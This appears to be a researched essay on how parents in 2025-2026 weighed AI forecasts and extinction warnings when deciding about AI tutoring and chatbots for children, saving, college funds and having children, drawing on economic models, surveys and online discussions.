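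There is little support for the idea that many children will fall in love with an AI. There is more reason to worry that people will use AI companions as a substitute for the human contact children need most, as Dana Suskind, the founder of a research centre on early childhood, fears in Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026). Wise's caution still seems sensible for a young child, who loses little by waiting. A child who first uses a chatbot at twelve will use very different software from what she missed at six. The argument for caution is much weaker when applied to an AI maths tutor that a parent supervises.

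### Targets, rules and neither

In October 2025 New York magazine ran *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025), a feature on parents who were preparing their children for AI. It opens with Wise and credits her with asking a question that no bestselling child-rearing guru had asked. Wise, whose children were by then 4, 9 and 11, told Wallace that she and some other parents thought there might be big changes "in the next decade or two", which is more definite than anything in the essay. If the changes took ten years, her eldest would be 21 and perhaps at work, while her youngest would be 14 and still at school, so the same forecast could call for different advice for each child.

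Alpha School, a network of American private schools, has come closest to the tutor of Wise's dream world, except that its tutor is software. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work with an app and the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate them but don't plan lessons. Alpha promises that pupils will learn twice as much as their peers. In *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Randolph reports that most campuses charge $40,000 to $75,000 a year and that Alpha hasn't released the data behind its claims.

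Some internal figures have come out anyway. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, reports that only 42% of pupils met the goal of learning twice as fast in both maths and reading. That goal is ambitious, and a pupil who learned one and a half times as fast as her peers would still miss it. The harder problem is that these pupils aren't typical. Only about a fifth of them scored at or below the national midpoint in maths, compared with half of all children, and just 37% of that fifth met the growth goal. Their parents can also afford the fees and care enough about schooling to pay them. Children with these advantages might learn quickly at almost any school.

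More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform. This is a fairer test, because their schools can't remove pupils who struggle and don't offer the prizes that Alpha uses to motivate its own. *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Texas rejected Alpha's application to open a publicly funded charter school, but that most of Alpha's private campuses in the state can take state vouchers.

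AI tutoring may well work. Randolph describes a randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course, in which the median gain for students with an AI tutor was more than twice that for students in an active-learning class. But they were university students, and their professors had trained the tutor. One of those professors, Kelly Miller, thinks Alpha's approach is better than what most schools do now, but she uses AI for basic material so that she can spend class time on harder work with her students. She asks "what's the point?" if there is no relationship between teacher and student. Wise would probably ask the same about relationships with classmates.

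Aaron Stupple, a physician, takes the opposite approach to Alpha. In *The Sovereign Child* (2025) he argues for raising children without rules, even about food, sleep and screens. He thinks parents should look for solutions the child likes, because children learn by trying out their own ideas, and rules mostly teach them to get around their parents. This approach is appealing if nobody knows what children should be learning. A reader of Wise's essay who has four sons had a similar thought about his own childhood. His parents let him use a computer from about 1988 without knowing how it might be useful, and his present job didn't exist then.

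Wise's approach differs greatly from both. She leaves the targets to an ordinary school, makes room for fun around it, and keeps a rule about chatbots. The evidence on chatbots favours her approach over Stupple's, which relies on children noticing what is bad for them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the warm chatbot appealed most to the young people with the weakest relationships and the most anxiety, who may also have the most to lose from relying on it.

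## Saving, study and family plans as AI advanced, 2025 to 2026

Wise was writing mostly for people who had already thought about AI timelines. By September 2026 the same worry was reaching parents on the school run. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported for CNN on Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, DC. Kinder had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye when she read posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction, and she stopped in the street. She already knew the subject, having left her job as a researcher at the Brookings Institution to start an organisation concerned with AI and jobs. But she "immediately reacted to it as a mother" and cleared her schedule.

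Warnings like these spread that month after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people took this for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was about to go public. Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had held similar views for years, which is a good reason to think Hubinger was sincere, though his estimate could still be wrong.

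Ordinary causes kill well under 1% of American children between the ages of four and fourteen. A parent who believes Hubinger's estimate must therefore consider AI a bigger danger to a four-year-old than all of those causes combined. Parents can reduce some ordinary risks with car seats and vaccines, but most can do very little about AI.

Six days before CNN's report, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) warned in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an opinion piece for Time, that people could become "so consumed by what might go wrong" that they stop noticing what is starting to go right. This is sensible advice about how to talk to children, but it is much less useful for deciding what to expect or what to do about a college fund, because AI could cure diseases for ten years and still end in catastrophe.

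### Money put aside

Saving makes sense if a dollar will do more good later than now. The possibility of extinction or post-scarcity makes that less likely, because after extinction nobody would be left to spend the money, and in a post-scarcity world everyone would already have plenty.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, built a theory of interest rates on this. In their good case, AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year. In their bad case, it causes human extinction. People who expect either have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule shows how this works:

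r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Extinction has a much smaller effect at the odds Hubinger gave. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so it adds only about one point to r. It reduces the expected value of money a family plans to spend in ten years by a tenth, which is roughly what they would lose to an investment fund that charges 1% a year, and people often accept such fees. Someone who stops saving because of a 10% risk of extinction is either also expecting abundance or overreacting.

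Chow and colleagues also found that in past data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledged that this is only a correlation and that the data points aren't independent, but they found similar results using forecasts from 89 countries. When they first made the argument, in a forum post, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

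A third possibility is that people expect fast growth but fear they won't share in it. The world's total income could grow by 30% a year while a bookkeeper loses her job and gets none of the gain. If she sees this coming, she has a strong reason to save. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which households differ and AI can automate most labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If Maresca is right, low interest rates are weak evidence that investors expect slow growth.

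*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives another reason to save. In its model, the income people now earn by working comes from AI instead, and each household's share of it depends on the wealth the household already holds. One of Wise's readers planned to leave their children an inheritance for the same reason.

To see how these reasons combine, suppose two parents value a dollar spent today at 1. They agree on what a saved dollar would be worth in each of four futures, but disagree on how likely each future is.

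| Future | Worth of a saved dollar | First parent's probability | Second parent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal life | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Job loss without abundance | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Abundance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Expected worth of saving** | | **1.14** | **0.74** |

The first parent should save the dollar and the second should spend it. They give the same probabilities to normal life and to abundance, but the first puts the chance of job loss 0.2 higher than the second does, and the chance of catastrophe 0.2 lower. Spending becomes the better choice when the chance of job loss falls below 23%. So a parent can be quite gloomy about AI and still have good reason to save, if they are mostly worried about work.

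The table counts every dollar saved as equally valuable, but in practice some are worth more than others. For someone who has just lost a job, the first three months' rent is worth far more than twice its value today, and the twentieth month's rent much less. So even the second parent should probably keep an emergency fund before following Wise's "more grasshopper, less ant".

Scott Alexander thinks the job-loss row deserves very little weight. In his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (released as a podcast reading in January 2026), he makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who are rushing to get rich before AI permanently fixes everyone's place in society. He thinks that in nearly all futures either everyone dies or there is post-scarcity, with only a "tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs own everything. Even there, he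 says, the worst case is owning a moon in one of the galaxies of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. Alexander would rather people used these years to do something future historians will remember.

Many Astral Codex Ten readers thought the risk of most people being left poor was greater than that. One argued that throughout history, the rich have normally kept everything unless someone forced them to share. Another pointed out that workers today can refuse to work, but once nobody needs their labor, a government could halve the income of anyone whose politics it disliked. A more optimistic reader counted 236 billionaire signatories to the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half of one's fortune, and said that one generous person would be enough. A reader who had spent a career in charities replied that donors are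 mostly sincere, but none gives enough, with few enough conditions, to change the lives of most of a population.

Investors who expect to own part of a galaxy have to assume that property rights will last. The LessWrong reply *on owning galaxies* calls that assumption a failure of imagination. One of Alexander's readers argued that if today's political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, nobody has any reason to respect investors' shares.

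This argument works fairly well against buying shares in the hope of owning a galaxy, but it doesn't address the years before then. A government may take three years to replace lost wages, and the mortgage is due every month. Property rights would probably still hold during that time, because existing institutions would still be working, only slowly. Alexander was writing for people who could get through those years without trouble, but most parents can't. For them, the job-loss row is mainly about the gap between losing wages and having them replaced.

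Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with most savers about the bottom row. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%. For saving to make sense at those odds, a saved dollar must be worth more than 2, on average, in the futures where people survive. In the example, even certain job loss would not make it worth that much. His decision not to save follows from his forecast, but it isn't a response to recent progress, since he hasn't paid into his retirement account "for a decade". He is also less certain than the article's headline suggests. He told the Atlantic's podcast that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and is doing everything he can to stop it.

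Fear of catastrophe seems to have affected ordinary savers before. At the end of 1983, according to Gallup, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more; by 1989 the figure was 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare people who feared nuclear war with people who didn't. Those who feared it were less likely to be saving, even after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The surveys can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, but they are fairly good evidence that fear of war led at least some people to save less, as the theory predicts.

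The size of the effect is much less certain. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compares 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 points lower where the share of people expecting a world war was ten points higher. At that rate, the 23-point drop in American fear of war between 1983 and 1989 would have raised saving by more than nine points, but American saving fell over the decade. Fear of war may well affect saving, but other factors clearly had a larger effect in that period.

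### College funds and courses

Parents of young children have to decide how much to save for college long before they know what a degree will be worth. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) reports a survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company. It found that 15% of parents had already started saving less for higher education because they doubted that a degree would justify its cost in an economy shaped by AI, and that 27% were rethinking their savings targets. Prior doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the questions, which makes the results harder to interpret. The 15% would include both parents who went from saving $300 a month to $250 and parents who stopped altogether, and parents are more likely to blame AI if the question mentions it first.

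When a mother asked Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, whether she should bother saving for college for her four- and five-year-olds, he answered, "Probably not." Those children would normally start college around 2040 and graduate around 2044, so he was forecasting a labour market roughly eighteen years ahead.

Shaan Patel, the founder of the test-preparation company Prep Expert, told Prior that savings keep a child's options open. Patel makes a living from college applicants, but the argument is good whichever forecast is right, though it depends on where the money is kept. American 529 plans let savings grow untaxed and charge no tax on withdrawals for education, but a family that takes the money out for something else normally pays tax and a penalty on the gains. Rather than not save, a parent who thinks there may be no college worth paying for would probably do better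 to keep some of the fund in an ordinary account, which gives up part of the tax break but lets the family spend that money on anything.

In a 2026 global survey by the Digital Education Council, which Prior also cites, 41% of college students feared that AI would reduce job opportunities in their chosen field. Moe Manshad, who teaches business intelligence at the University of Northern Colorado, expects degrees built around projects, internships and hands-on AI work to keep their value, and those that mostly reward attendance to lose it. If Manshad is right, a family does better to keep the fund and choose the course later.

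A student who does change subject may just be responding to a weak job market, whatever its cause. Patel puts unemployment at 7.0% among computer science majors, about the same as among fine arts majors, while Prior puts it at 2.1% among nursing graduates. A student could switch from computer science to nursing because of that difference, without having any view about transformative AI.

### A child now or later

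It is much harder to tell whether AI is changing how many children people have. Birth rates in rich countries were falling long before ChatGPT, and a couple may put off having a baby because of AI, the rent or their relationship. Asking people whether they worry about AI and whether they want children wouldn't separate these reasons. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people over time and checking whether their plans changed when their expectations of AI did.

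In November 2025, LessWrong users again discussed whether to have children, and one thought it would be fine to have a child who would probably die at ten or twenty. If humanity was going to lose a war, this user wanted to lose it with one more person to love on their side. A lack of time and of money for childcare stood in the way, and a million dollars might have changed the decision. Would-be parents therefore have a reason to keep saving even if they take extinction seriously.

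Another participant wanted to wait until after the singularity to become a parent, when the world would be safe for a child. They expected that having a baby now would give them a strong urge to protect it, make them feel helpless, and leave them less time for the little they could do about the danger. Habryka had raised the concern about time in 2021. The helplessness is a separate concern, and Kinder's reaction outside the school makes it easy to believe. Mowshowitz had counted having something to protect as a benefit of parenthood, which is probably true for people who can do something to protect their children.

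An opponent of creating new lives objected that nobody sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Someone replied that a child with cancer dies earlier than other children their age, whereas an extinction kills them all at about the same time. This removes one part of the harm, since the child isn't left out as friends grow up, but the child still loses just as many years.

### How far to act on a forecast

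Families who change their plans because of short AI timelines are relying on a forecast, and forecasts differ by decades. Chow and colleagues cite two surveys in which the median machine learning researcher expected AI to outperform people at every task by about 2060. In a third survey, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers depended on how the question was asked.

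Those surveys date from 2023 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI, so parents have good reason to plan for somewhat earlier dates. Hubinger and Soares both take seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone within ten years, which would require extremely capable systems by the mid-2030s.

Even if AI takes decades to outperform people at everything, it could cause large changes sooner. For example, it could put half of all accountants out of work long before it outperforms the best judges. A forecaster whose median date is 2050 also thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one. A child who is four now will be 28 in 2050, so a transformation around then would leave time for a fairly normal education and the first years of a career, while a transformation in the early 2030s would not.

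Parents can act before settling this, because many of the steps are easy to undo. A family can save a little less for a year and take the trip, and a student who leaves computer science can usually go back. Pulling a child out of education for good, or running up debts on the assumption that nobody will collect them, could ruin a normal future. Wise's fear of being a crackpot with children who can't cope is a fear of steps like these.

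Small steps can also add up to one that can't be undone. A year without retirement contributions hardly matters, but ten years, as in Soares's case, is a quarter of a working life, and a person can skip all ten without ever deciding to. A parent who cuts back because of AI would do well to set a date to review the decision.

Having a child is irreversible, and so eventually is waiting, at an age people can't know exactly in advance. A 27-year-old who is unsure about AI can wait three years, see how accurate the forecasts were, and probably still choose whether to have a child. A 39-year-old who waits three years may well lose that choice.
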